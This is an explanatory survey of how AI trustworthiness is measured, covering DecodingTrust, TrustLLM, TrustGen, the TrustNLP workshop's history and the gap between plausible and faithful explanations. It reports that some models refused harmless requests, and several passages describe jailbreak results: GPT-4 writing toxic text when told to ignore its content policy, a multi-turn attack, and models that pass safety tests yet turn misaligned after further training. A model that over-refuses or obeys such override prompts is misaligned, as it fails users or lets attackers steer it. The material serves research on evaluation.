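To test whether a system is trustworthy, people first have to divide trustworthiness into properties narrow enough to measure. Governments and researchers have both drawn up lists of these properties. The European Commission's expert group published its seven requirements in 2019. In January 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI.

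Researchers' lists often come with a benchmark, a set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests models on eight properties. *TrustLLM* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) sets out eight principles and tests models on six of them. The table groups the items on all four lists roughly by subject.

| Subject | EU guidelines (2019) | NIST framework (2023) | DecodingTrust (2023) | TrustLLM (2024) |
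|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable | – | Truthfulness |
| Coping with attacks and unusual inputs | Technical robustness and safety | Secure and resilient | Adversarial robustness; out-of-distribution robustness; robustness to adversarial demonstrations | Robustness |
| Avoiding harm | Technical robustness and safety | Safe | Toxicity | Safety |
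| Equal treatment | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Stereotype bias; fairness | Fairness |
| Personal information | Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced | Privacy | Privacy |
| Moral judgement | – | – | Machine ethics | Machine ethics |
| Openness and explanation | Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | – | Transparency (not tested) |
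| Human responsibility | Human agency and oversight; accountability | Accountable and transparent | – | Accountability (not tested) |
| Wider effects | Societal and environmental well-being | – | – | – |

The policy lists include duties for organisations, such as keeping a person in charge of the system. The benchmarks cannot test whether a company does this, because they assess only a model's answers. Properties with the same name may also have different meanings. Privacy in the EU guidelines includes how a company handles the data it collects, while in DecodingTrust it means what a model reveals in its output.

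### What the tests measure

The first two properties below come from TrustLLM and the rest from DecodingTrust.

- Truthfulness: whether a model's statements are accurate, including when it has only its training to go on.
- Safety: whether a model avoids toxic output and resists misuse and jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get round its restrictions.
- Toxicity: how offensive a model's worst continuation of a text is in 25 attempts, according to an automatic detector.
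- Stereotype bias: how often a model agrees with stereotypes about particular groups of people.
- Adversarial robustness: accuracy on text that someone has altered in order to cause mistakes.
- Out-of-distribution robustness: accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of text, such as Shakespearean English, and readiness to admit ignorance of events after the model's training.
- Robustness to adversarial demonstrations: accuracy when the prompt contains misleading worked examples.
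- Privacy: how often a model reveals email addresses from its training data, or personal details from earlier in a conversation.
- Machine ethics: how well a model recognises immoral actions, even when the prompt describes the harm as accidental.
- Fairness: how much a model's predictions differ between groups, such as men and women.

### From a prompt to a fairness score

The fairness test in DecodingTrust uses Adult, a dataset of US census records. Wang and colleagues turned each record into a written description of a person's age, education, work, race, sex and other attributes. One describes a 19-year-old white woman who finished high school, has never married and works 24 hours a week. The model has to predict whether she earns more than $50,000 a year.

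The researchers then compare how often the model predicts a high income for men and for women:

$$M=\bigl|\Pr(f(x)=1\mid\text{male})-\Pr(f(x)=1\mid\text{female})\bigr|$$

*f(x)* = 1 means that the model predicted a high income for person *x*. For example, if it did so for 46 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women, *M* would be 0.21. These counts are invented, but 0.21 was GPT-4's actual gap on 200 people, among whom high incomes were equally common for both sexes. GPT-3.5's gap was 0.17.

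In a second test, the prompt included 32 worked examples before the question. When high incomes were equally common among the men and women in the examples, the gap between GPT-4's predictions for men and women was 0.10. It rose to 0.28 when every man in the examples had a high income and no woman did.

The final score averages the gap over three settings (no examples, unbalanced examples and balanced examples) and turns it into a number out of 100:

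$$\text{Fairness}=100\left(1-\frac{M_{\text{none}}+M_{\text{unbalanced}}+M_{\text{balanced}}}{3}\right)$$

GPT-4 scored 46.3, 80.0 and 55.0 in the three settings, an average of 60.4, but the summary table in *DecodingTrust* lists its total as 63.67. GPT-3.5's listed total also differs slightly from its average, but it scored well above GPT-4 on either figure.

A high fairness score doesn't necessarily mean that a model predicts income well. A model that predicted a low income for everybody would have no gap and would score 100. In some of the tests, more of the men really did have high incomes, so a model that got every answer right would lose points. Four of the six open models that Wang and colleagues tested scored 100, and the researchers warn that a higher fairness score also indicates weaker prediction.

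Those six were small models that anyone could download. The other two in the study were the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The next table gives the scores of three of the eight models, and higher scores are better throughout.

| Property | Llama 2 7B Chat | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 80.0 | 47.0 | 41.0 |
| Stereotype bias | 97.6 | 87.0 | 77.0 |
| Adversarial robustness | 51.0 | 56.7 | 64.0 |
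| Out-of-distribution robustness | 75.7 | 73.6 | 87.6 |
| Robustness to adversarial demonstrations | 55.5 | 81.3 | 77.9 |
| Privacy | 97.4 | 70.1 | 66.1 |
| Machine ethics | 40.6 | 86.4 | 76.6 |
| Fairness | 100.0 | 77.6 | 63.7 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the three, did worst on half of the properties. Its toxicity score is low mainly because half of that test uses hostile instructions. In 25 attempts per prompt, GPT-4 produced toxic text at least once for 0.3% of harmless prompts under ordinary instructions, and for 100% when told to ignore OpenAI's content policy and be rude. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was easier to mislead than GPT-3.5 because it followed instructions more precisely.

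### Newer benchmarks

Developers have long since replaced the models in that table. TrustLLM tested 16 models from the following few months on more than 30 datasets. More useful models were generally also more trustworthy, and commercial models generally did better than open ones. Some models, however, were so cautious that they refused harmless requests. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2024), a review that covers the TrustLLM results, names the Llama 2 family and the Chinese model ERNIE among these overcautious models.

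A fixed benchmark goes out of date, and models may memorise its questions. Several of the TrustLLM researchers therefore helped build TrustGen, which generates new questions for each round of testing. Huang, Gao and colleagues describe its three parts in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025). The first collects material, some of it from the web. The second turns this material into test cases. For instance, it might turn a statement that spitting in public is uncivilised into a question about whether doing so is good behaviour, with "no" as the correct answer. The third varies the wording and format, because models can be sensitive to both.

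TrustGen also covers models that generate or interpret images. Its 19 language models had average scores from 74.9 to 82.8 out of 100, and the top five, which included the open model Llama 3.1 70B, were within 0.7 points of each other. Truthfulness was the weakest property. No model scored above 68.2 for it, while most scored over 90 for robustness.

Small differences between these averages mean little, because the averages include fairness and privacy scores that probably contain a copying error. The two scores are identical to two decimal places for 16 of the 19 models.

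*TrustGen* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the version of the work that appeared at a major machine-learning conference, covers 39 models of all kinds and more than 25 narrower properties. It still reports significant weaknesses in fairness, privacy and resistance to hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. It also finds that open models now rival commercial ones. The 19 language models in the 2025 results all date from 2024 or earlier and include none of today's leading models. *TRUSTEVAL* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents the toolkit the team has released, which lets others run the tests on newer models.

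### Why explanations have no score

None of these benchmarks scores explanations. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Interpretability to Control* that neither DecodingTrust nor TrustLLM tests explainability, and that TrustLLM names transparency as a principle but does not test it. Under one of TrustGen's eight guidelines, developers should be open about a model's intended use and limitations, but transparency is not among the seven properties TrustGen tests.

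This omission is surprising because *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Xi and colleagues, 2025) collected 18 definitions of trust or trustworthiness and found that their most common elements were transparency, explainability and reliability.

The gap is also easy to overlook. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) labels benchmarks with the EU requirements they relate to. It lists MultiTrust, a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, under transparency, but MultiTrust tests truthfulness, safety, robustness, fairness and privacy. A regulator who relied on this label could think that MultiTrust tests a model's explanations.

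Some of what people mean by transparency would be fairly easy to score. An assessor could use a checklist to see whether a developer has published a model's limitations and test results. Explanations of individual outputs are harder to score because there is usually no correct answer to compare them with. TrustGen, by contrast, requires a correct answer for every test case that a model helps to write, and the Adult test has each person's recorded income as the correct answer.

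Suppose a classifier gives the film review from earlier a score of 0.90 for "positive", and an explanation attributes that score to the word "superb". A benchmark could grade the explanation by how well it matches the words human readers would highlight. But if the classifier had actually counted commas, this incorrect explanation would get full marks and an accurate one would get none. Comparison with human highlights can show whether an explanation is plausible, meaning convincing to people, but not whether it is faithful, meaning accurate about how the classifier reached its output.

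Toxicity also has no perfect answer key, but a reader can tell from the text alone that a reply is abusive, without knowing how the model produced it. Judging whether an explanation is faithful requires comparing it with the model's calculation, which may involve billions of parameters. The right explanation also varies between models, even when they give the same answer to the same question, so one answer key wouldn't work for all of them. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a model whose reasons they already know, as Ribeiro and colleagues did when they tested LIME on simple classifiers, but that doesn't show how well a method explains the models people use.

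### Improving one property can leave another behind

A model that scores better on one measurable property may score worse on another. Over-cautious models are safer but less useful, and GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on the Adult test but less fair. Two papers from the 2024 TrustNLP workshop examined such connections directly.

Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023), in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, asked whether making a classifier fairer also improves its explanations, and whether improving its explanations also makes it fairer. In one task, the classifier had to identify people's occupations from 10,000 short biographies covering five medical occupations, and they compared results for men and women. In the other, it had to identify the article of the human rights convention at issue in 4,500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and they compared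 results for Eastern European states with those for the rest.

Researchers trained versions of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, with five methods meant to increase fairness and three meant to produce good explanations. They measured fairness mainly by the score for whichever group did worse. For explanations, they measured how well the highlighted passages matched human choices and whether those passages were enough to support the prediction.

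The fairness methods often failed to make classifiers fair. In one experiment, Brandl and colleagues altered the training data so that every nurse was a woman and every surgeon a man. All five methods improved on a classifier with no correction, but nearly all of them scored 0 out of 100 at recognising male nurses and between 15 and 49 at recognising female surgeons. Only one method, which replaced names and gendered words with neutral ones, scored above 60 for both.

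On the unaltered data, Brandl and colleagues found that fairness and explanation quality were independent. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026), a follow-up on the same court cases, repeats their figures. The standard classifier's explanations scored 77.4 for whether the highlighted passages were sufficient, and scores for the fairness methods ranged only from 77.0 to 78.8.

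Improving one property didn't reliably harm the other, but a developer can't assume a fairer model will have better explanations. Brandl and colleagues calculated the explanation score with a separate, larger RoBERTa model so that every method was evaluated by the same model. The score therefore measures whether the highlighted passages are informative to another model, which is only indirect evidence that the original classifier relied on them.

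Bui and von der Wense (2024), in *The Trade-off between Performance, Efficiency, and Fairness in Adapter Modules*, studied a more efficient way to adapt a language model to a task such as detecting toxic comments. Developers traditionally adjust all of the model's parameters. With adapter modules, they leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small set of new ones, under 1% of the total in this study. Earlier research had shown that this saves time with little loss of accuracy, but had not tested how it affects fairness.

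Bui and von der Wense compared full training with two types of module, adapters and LoRA, on four models. They used two datasets of online comments and one of biographies, and averaged five training runs for each combination. With the modules, accuracy fell by less than 1% on average in almost every case, and each pass through the training data took about 30% less time. The effect on fairness was inconsistent.

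| Task | Group | Model and module | Change in fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts (HateXplain) | Religion | RoBERTa-large with LoRA | 4.9% worse |
| Toxic posts (HateXplain) | Race | RoBERTa-base with LoRA | 4.7% better |
| Toxic comments (Jigsaw) | Race | GPT-2 with LoRA | 2.7% worse |
| Occupation (BIOS) | Gender | RoBERTa-base with LoRA | 3.5% worse |

The modules usually added no bias against a group if the fully trained model had little, but if it was already quite biased, they could greatly reduce or increase the bias. Bui and von der Wense therefore recommend checking each case separately. They tested only small, older models, the largest with 355 million parameters, but they doubt that testing more models would change their main conclusion, because the results were already mixed.

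A single trust score would hide these differences. The unweighted average of the eight DecodingTrust scores is 74.7 for Llama 2 7B Chat and 69.2 for GPT-4, so Llama 2, a much weaker model, looks more trustworthy. Its lead depends on properties such as privacy and toxicity, and on a fairness score that it could have earned by giving everyone the same answer. On machine ethics, it trails GPT-4 by 36 points. Changing the weights would change the ranking, and no set of weights suits everyone, because people rely on different contracts. The operator of a discussion forum may care most about abusive output, while a company that screens job applicants may care most about equal treatment.

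With adapter modules, too, a combined score that rewarded faster training could rate the LoRA version of RoBERTa-large as an improvement, even though its errors on HateXplain had become less evenly distributed between posts that mention religion and posts that don't.

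## The TrustNLP workshop and what it has published

The TrustNLP workshop has met every year since 2021. Its founders thought researchers were studying the properties of a trustworthy system too separately. The studies by Brandl and colleagues and by Bui and von der Wense, which both examine how fairness interacts with other properties, appeared there. The 144 papers in the workshop's proceedings are a rough record of which properties NLP researchers worked on, and when.

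### How the workshop runs

Workshops at large NLP conferences usually spend a day on one subject, while the conferences themselves take papers on every subject. Organisers have to compete for a place at a conference. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional society, asked for workshop proposals for four of its 2021 conferences at once in its *First Joint Call for Workshop Proposals*. Proposals were due in October 2020, and decisions came a month later.

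Successful organisers then publish a call for papers, which lists the topics they want. Dhamala (2021, *CFP*) emailed TrustNLP's first call to several mailing lists the night before the original deadline, noting that the organisers had extended the deadline. Authors submit eight pages, or four for a short paper. Review is double-blind, so authors and reviewers don't know each other's identities.

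Papers already reviewed at a larger ACL conference, including those it rejected, can be submitted to TrustNLP through a fast track. Authors attach the old reviews and explain what they have revised since. The organisers required a minimum average rating of 2.5 for the 2025 edition, the *Fifth Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing*, and raised it to 2.75 in the latest call, *The 6th Trustworthy NLP Workshop at ACL 2026*.

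Authors also choose between two tracks. Archival papers are published in the proceedings, while non-archival papers are only presented at the workshop, so their authors can still publish them elsewhere. In 2023 the organisers accepted 41 of 57 submissions and put 28 of the accepted papers in the proceedings, according to *The Third Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing* (2023). In 2025 they accepted 45 of 66. These acceptance rates of around 70% suggest that selection is not very strict.

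The first workshop, held online, had three invited talks of 50 minutes each, eight paper presentations of about 15 minutes, a poster session and a mentoring meeting. Later editions added a panel discussion.

### The founding aim

In the introduction to the *First Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing* (2021), the organisers wrote that researchers had begun to work on fairness and privacy, but often without considering the two together. They gave the example of a conflict between the two. Checking whether a model predicts high incomes more often for men than for women, as in the Adult test, requires knowing which people are men and which are women, so a service that protects its users' privacy by never asking can't calculate the gap. The organisers invited papers on fairness, privacy, explanation, and causal and robust models.

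They kept much of the original topic list in 2026 and added to it.

| 2021 topic | Closest 2026 topic |
|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Privacy-preserving model training |
| Fairness and bias | Fairness and bias |
| Explainability and interpretability | Explainability and interpretability |
| Accountability | Accountability, safety and robustness |
| Ethics | Ethics, social responsibility and dual use |
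| Causal inference | Causal inference and fair machine learning |
| Secure and trustworthy data generation | Secure, faithful, safe and trustworthy data or language generation |
| Industry applications | Industry applications |
| – | Unlearning and model editing |
| – | Culturally aware and inclusive LLMs |
| – | Red-teaming, attacks and defences |
| – | Hallucination and unqualified suggestion |
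| – | Toxic language |

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a result would be almost the same without any one person's data. Unlearning means removing something a model has learned, and red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. Most of the new topics concern systems that write text. Unlike a sentiment classifier, which can only mislabel a film review as "positive" or "negative", these systems can invent a scene that isn't in the film.

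The founders' example has attracted little work. In August 2026, the organisers, Gupta and colleagues, published a study in which they labelled all 144 archival papers by subject. They gave about 20 papers more than one label, and roughly half of those are from 2026. None is labelled with both fairness and privacy. Three are labelled with both fairness and explainability: the study by Brandl and colleagues and two papers from 2022. These counts may be slightly low because the annotators read only titles and abstracts and recorded only each paper's main subjects. Even so, researchers at the workshop have mostly presented work on one property at a time.

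### Who organises it and who pays

Amazon has been heavily involved from the start. Four of the seven organisers in 2021 worked at Alexa AI, the company's voice-assistant research group, and a fifth, Kai-Wei Chang of the University of California, Los Angeles, was also an Amazon visiting academic. Seven of the ten organisers in 2023 had an Amazon post, as did seven of the thirteen in 2026. The exception is *The 2nd Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing* (2022), which lists two of six organisers at Amazon. Two others are listed only under their universities, but the 2023 list also gives both an Amazon affiliation.

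Amazon sponsored the 2023 workshop, and *The 5th Workshop on Trustworthy NLP* (2025) acknowledges Amazon and the bank Capital One as sponsors. Meta joined them in 2026. Each sponsor employed at least one of that year's organisers, and the organisers from Meta and Capital One had been at Amazon the year before. The organisers said they would spend the money on diversity, participation and mentoring.

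Organisers choose the topics and invited speakers, so people employed by companies that build language models have had a large say in what counts as trustworthiness at the workshop. It would be hard to show that this has skewed the agenda. For instance, none of the topic lists mentions energy use, which falls under one of the European Commission's seven requirements, but DecodingTrust and TrustLLM don't test for it either.

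The affiliations also don't show that Amazon's own papers are accepted more easily. Blind review offers some protection against favouritism, but readers can't check for it because the proceedings don't give acceptance rates by employer. Organisers do publish at the workshop. Aram Galstyan, an organiser in 2022, co-wrote one of that year's eight papers, and Chang co-wrote one in 2025. The early editions had so few papers that one or two from the organisers' circle could noticeably change the mix of topics.

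### From embeddings to agents

The early papers were mainly about classifiers, word embeddings and the text used to train them. One from 2021 compared gender bias in Wikipedia across nine languages, including Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, and showed that measures of bias designed for English must be adapted carefully for other languages. In 2022, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkir tested Delphi, a model built to make moral judgements, and found that its answers reflected the moral principles of the groups its annotators came from.

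Chat models brought different problems. "Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?" (2023) dealt with the possibility that ChatGPT had been trained on the test questions, which would inflate its scores. By 2025 several papers were testing whole conversations. One abstract in TrustNLP (2025) describes an automated attack that takes place over several turns of conversation and in several languages. After five turns in English, the models were on average 71% more vulnerable than after the first. An increase of that size would raise a 10% rate of unsafe replies, for example, to about 17%.

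In 2026, Bugaud tried harmful requests on models with downloadable weights and found that compliance depended heavily on the subject. The models complied with 15% of requests about human trafficking and 86% of requests to design surveillance, so a user could learn little about either from a safety test that reports only a single average.

Bakman and colleagues proved that testing a model from outside can't guarantee how it will behave after its next update. They showed that a model can pass every safety test and then become severely misaligned after one step of further training on harmless material. This limits Shen's argument that black-box access is enough for trust, since each new version would need testing again.

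### Counting six years of papers

Gupta and colleagues sorted the papers into six categories. They started from the six properties that TrustLLM tests, merged safety with machine ethics, placed toxicity under fairness, and added explainability because many early papers were about it. A paper could belong to several categories or none.

One of the researchers labelled all 144 papers from their titles and abstracts. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic and Nova Lite 2.0 from Amazon, then repeated the task with the same instructions. All three agreed completely on 87 papers. For the other 57, the researcher looked at the models' suggestions and made the final decision.

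The models agreed with the researcher on 92.2% and 90.5% of individual decisions. Most of these decisions are easy, which makes the high agreement less impressive. Each paper required six yes-or-no decisions, 864 in all, and the final table contains only 153 labels, so an annotator who never assigned a label would match it about 82% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

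Here *p_o* is the observed rate of agreement and *p_e* is the rate expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses the label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. Only 9 papers have the privacy label, so someone who never used it would agree on 135 of 144 papers, or 94%, and have a kappa of 0. Both models scored 0.88 for privacy. They scored 0.89 and 0.78 for fairness, 0.74 and 0.65 for explainability, and 0.53 and 0.51 for safety, the lowest of the categories.

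The table gives the number of papers in each category, with the share of that year's papers in brackets.

| Category | 2021 (8 papers) | 2022 (8) | 2023 (28) | 2024 (21) | 2025 (38) | 2026 (41) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and bias | 2 (25%) | 3 (38%) | 6 (21%) | 6 (29%) | 7 (18%) | 6 (15%) |
| Robustness and attacks | 0 | 0 | 6 (21%) | 5 (24%) | 8 (21%) | 8 (20%) |
| Privacy | 1 (13%) | 0 | 6 (21%) | 0 | 1 (3%) | 1 (2%) |
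| Machine ethics and safety | 0 | 2 (25%) | 3 (11%) | 3 (14%) | 3 (8%) | 9 (22%) |
| Truthfulness | 0 | 0 | 6 (21%) | 5 (24%) | 14 (37%) | 13 (32%) |
| Explainability | 5 (63%) | 4 (50%) | 2 (7%) | 3 (14%) | 2 (5%) | 13 (32%) |

Truthfulness accounted for 37% of papers in 2025, 32% in 2026 and 34% across both years. Gupta and colleagues give the 2025 figure as the share "by 2025-2026". They also call fairness the most consistent theme, and the number of fairness papers has stayed at six or seven a year since 2023. But the workshop has grown, so the share of papers on fairness has roughly halved since 2024. Robustness has had the steadiest share since 2023.

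Explainability's share of papers has changed the most, falling from 5 of 8 in 2021 to 2 of 38 in 2025 and then rising to 13 of 41 in 2026. In their text, Gupta and colleagues also give the 2026 figure as 11, and they give 8 for safety where their table has 9. The table is probably right, because the published labels for 40 of the 41 papers include 12 for explainability and 8 for safety. The remaining paper, about how models represent refusals internally, plausibly belongs in both categories, which would make the totals 13 and 9.

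Gupta and colleagues attribute the return of explainability to mechanistic interpretability. Judging by their titles, about ten of the 13 papers study the inner workings of models. Others are more like the workshop's early papers, including one that compares the words that models and people pick out as reasons for a classification.

The size of the rise depends on the annotator. By the models' labels, explainability still rose clearly, from 4 papers in 2025 to 9 or 10 in 2026. The rise in safety papers is more doubtful, because the researcher's labels show an increase from 3 to 9, but Claude's show one from 6 to about 9. The difference comes largely from papers on jailbreaks and red-teaming, which the researcher usually labelled as robustness and Claude as both robustness and safety.

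### Whether topics follow new models

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the workshop's topics lag behind advances in AI. Robustness and truthfulness first appeared at TrustNLP in July 2023, at the first edition after ChatGPT's release, with six papers each. The 2024 papers on trade-offs came after better models and downloadable alternatives, and the 2026 papers on safety and on models' internals came after agents.

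The 2021 and 2022 editions are a weak baseline because the study includes only eight papers from each. Since 2023, about 21% of papers have been on robustness. If the true share had been the same earlier, an edition of eight papers would have had none about 15% of the time, and two in a row would have had none only about 2% of the time. The absence of robustness papers from both early editions therefore probably wasn't just luck. Still, one paper can noticeably change an early figure. The 2022 contents page lists a ninth paper, on evaluating models trained with the help of explanations, that is not in the study. Including it would raise that year's explainability share from 50% to 56%.

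A bigger difficulty is that the organisers changed the topics they asked for. The 2021 call mentioned robust models, but its topic list didn't include attacks or hallucination. The 2025 and 2026 lists include both. Some of the shift may therefore reflect the call for papers. The organisers presumably changed the call because the technology had changed, so the two explanations are compatible, but the counts aren't enough to separate them.

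Many of the 2023 papers also have little visible connection to chat models. The robustness papers include a defence for BERT, an attack on models for Tibetan script and a project to adapt English attacks to Chinese. Several of the privacy papers are about disguising personal details in text. ChatGPT appears in only one of the 28 titles. The workshop more than tripled in size that year, and a larger workshop will cover more subjects whatever the reason for its growth.

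The later examples are even weaker. Agents may well have made safety more urgent, but it isn't obvious why they would lead people to study models' internals. Elsewhere in the study, Gupta and colleagues give a better explanation, which is that new methods made an old question answerable again. They also claim a stable lag of some months behind each advance but don't measure it. Important models now come out every year, so nearly any change in topic will follow one of them. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they identified the pattern in hindsight and don't know whether it will continue.

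### Whether the workshop mirrors the field

TrustNLP is small, so its history matters more if it resembles that of the wider field. To check whether it does, Gupta and colleagues collected main-track papers from four large NLP conferences between 2021 and 2026. They kept the 2,169 whose titles contained any of 30 keywords, such as "fairness", "jailbreak" or "interpretability", and had Claude Sonnet 5 label them. They report that TrustNLP's mix of topics closely follows the average of the four conferences.

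The keywords partly determine the result, since a list with many words for attacks will return many papers on attacks. Some of TrustNLP's own papers might not pass the filter, such as "Single-Layer Activation Edits Easily Corrupt Factual Recall but Rarely Repair It", whose title has none of the 14 keywords named in the study. Similar papers at the large conferences could be missing from the comparison, which would matter most for recent work on models' internals.

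The published chart also pools all the years, so it doesn't show whether the field's interest in explanation fell and recovered as TrustNLP's did. TrustNLP has published only a small part of the research on explanation. It had 14 explainability papers in its first four years, whereas Calderon and Reichart gathered 2,009 papers from 2015 to 2024 on interpretability in NLP.

Researchers could also submit papers on explanations elsewhere. *From Insights to Actions* (2024) counted 477 papers in the interpretability tracks of ACL and EMNLP, two of the largest NLP conferences, compared with 130 in ethics. Interpretability was the sixth largest of 27 tracks. The decline at TrustNLP is therefore weak evidence for Gupta and colleagues' suggestion that older methods of explanation had lost their relevance.

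TrustNLP can be expected to resemble the large conferences somewhat, since it shares reviewers' ratings with them through the fast track and draws on the same community. The study's authors also had an interest in the result of the comparison, because 12 of the 13 have helped organise the workshop. They acknowledge that the study covers one venue and mostly English-language research, and that it leaves out non-archival papers, which were 13 of the 41 accepted in 2023. To their credit, they also published every label, so readers can redo the counts.

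### Other workshops

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, is older than TrustNLP. Its 2018 proceedings contain the paper that introduced GLUE, the benchmark whose leaderboard Ethayarajh and Jurafsky later criticised. For its ninth edition, in Budapest in October 2026, BlackboxNLP opened a special track for repeating well-known interpretability results. The organisers worried about evidence that popular methods can produce plausible explanations even for an untrained network with random parameters. They asked for proper controls, such as random baselines, and for tests on new models and datasets.

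Privacy also has its own workshop series, PrivateNLP. RC Trust (2026), a German research centre, describes the seventh workshop, whose subjects include differential privacy, unlearning and attacks that recover memorised text. The workshop met in San Diego on 3 July 2026, the day before TrustNLP met in the same city, so it isn't surprising that TrustNLP published only one privacy paper that year. But if privacy and fairness researchers meet separately, they can easily neglect the conflict that the founders described.

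Machine-learning researchers use "trustworthy" somewhat differently. A workshop on 27 April 2026 at ICLR, one of their main conferences, covered language, images, audio and time series. Its call for papers, UC San Diego's *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI*, listed interpretability, robustness, uncertainty and safety, including the safety of agents, as suggested topics, but not fairness or privacy. All the workshop's papers were non-archival, so there are no proceedings for a count like the one for TrustNLP.

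### A contest in explaining translation scores

Workshops can also run a shared task, in which every team works on the same data and the organisers score the results. Eval4NLP, a workshop on evaluating NLP systems, ran one in 2021 that ranked explanations. *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation* (Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the first shared task on explaining automatic evaluation scores in NLP.

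The teams built systems that judge a machine translation without seeing a correct one. For each sentence, a system had to return a score for overall quality and, as the explanation, a number for each word, with higher numbers for the words that made the translation worse.

To create an answer key, the organisers had bilingual annotators rate translations in four language pairs and highlight the words that justified any rating below perfect. Three annotators worked on each Estonian–English and Romanian–English sentence, and up to four on the others. A word counted as an error if most of the annotators highlighted it. Agreement between annotators on individual words was moderate, with kappas from 0.42 to 0.67.

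One Romanian sentence says that Serbian troops began pursuing the retreating Austrians. The machine translation was:

> Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal

All three annotators highlighted "withdrawal", and two highlighted "Austria" and "in", so these are the three errors. Suppose a system gives its highest number to "withdrawal", followed by "Austria", "pursuing" and "in", with the other six words below them (this ranking is invented). Fomicheva and colleagues used three measures:

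- Recall at top-K takes as many of the highest-ranked words as there are errors, and gives the share of the errors found. The top three words include two of the three errors, so the result is 0.67.
- AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen error ranks above a randomly chosen correct word. There are 3 × 7 = 21 such pairs, and the system gets all of them right except "in" against "pursuing". The result is 20/21, or 0.95. Random numbers would give about 0.5.
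- Average precision goes down the ranking and, at each error, records the share of words so far that are errors. Here the values are 1, 1 and 3/4, with an average of 0.92.

Six teams took part. The table compares two of their systems with two baselines from the organisers, using AUC for the words of the translation.

| System | Estonian–English | Romanian–English | Russian–German | German–Chinese |
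|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICT-Kyoto | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| IST-Unbabel, without word labels | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| LIME baseline | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Random numbers | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

NICT-Kyoto won on three of the four language pairs. Its team had translated many sentences by machine, compared the results with human translations to find probable errors, and trained the system to spot them. IST-Unbabel took its numbers from the attention weights of a network that scored whole sentences. These weights control how much the network draws on each word as it processes the others. LIME, which had recovered over 90% of the important words in simple classifiers, did little better than random numbers on two language pairs and worse on the other two.

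The answer key recorded which words people considered errors, not which words affected the scoring model's output, so LIME's poor result doesn't show that it described the model wrongly. Fomicheva and colleagues say that their task measures plausibility, though they also hoped it would help explain how the systems reach their scores.

NICT-Kyoto's winning system had by far the best word rankings on German–Chinese, but the correlation between its sentence scores and the human ratings was only 0.29. The University of Maryland's system had a higher correlation, 0.50, but its word rankings were much worse, with an AUC of 0.63. NICT-Kyoto had trained its system to find errors directly, so the system could highlight the right words even when its score for the sentence was wrong.

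## Convincing explanations and faithful explanations

The 2021 translation contest scored explanations against words that annotators had highlighted. A year earlier, most research on explaining a model's outputs included no such test. Of the 50 papers that Danilevsky and colleagues surveyed, 32 had no standardised evaluation of their explanations or only an informal one, usually a discussion of how well some examples fitted human intuition. Twelve compared explanations with reference answers and nine asked between 1 and 25 people to judge them, with a few papers doing both. Many papers also didn't state what they were evaluating, so a good result could mean either that people found an explanation convincing or that it described the model correctly.

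### One explanation, two models

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warned against confusing an explanation's plausibility (how convincing it is to people) with its faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output). A lot of later work on testing explanations starts from this distinction.

Keeping the explanation fixed while changing the model shows that the two qualities are independent. For example, an explanation might highlight "superb" as the reason the film review "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb" scored 0.90. One classifier might calculate the score from word weights, as in the logistic regression example (+2.9 for "superb", −1.1 for "thin", +0.4 for "but"). Another might return 0.90 for any review with exactly one comma and 0.30 for everything else.

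| Text | Word-adding classifier | Comma-counting classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Full review | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Without "superb" | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| Without the comma | 0.90 | 0.30 |

Readers see the same highlight in both cases, so it is equally plausible. It is faithful only to the word-adding classifier, and even for that one it leaves out "thin". Highlighting the comma would be faithful to the other classifier, but most readers would think it absurd.

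Jacovi and Goldberg give a more realistic case, in which developers add a separate text generator to a model and train the generator on explanations that people wrote. Its sentences will sound like human reasons, but nothing guarantees that they describe what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees an explanation alongside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and assumes it shows how the model reached that prediction. In that situation, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

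### Why people can't grade faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg's main proposal for testing faithfulness is to exclude human judgment. Someone who approves of a highlighted word is judging whether it is a good reason for the answer. She can't judge whether the model relied on it, because if she already understood the model she wouldn't need the explanation.

The rule also excludes human-written answer keys, because these penalise an accurate explanation of a model's mistake, such as one that highlights "Posting" for the newsgroup classifier. It allows an answer key that comes from the model itself, like the one Ribeiro and colleagues used to test LIME.

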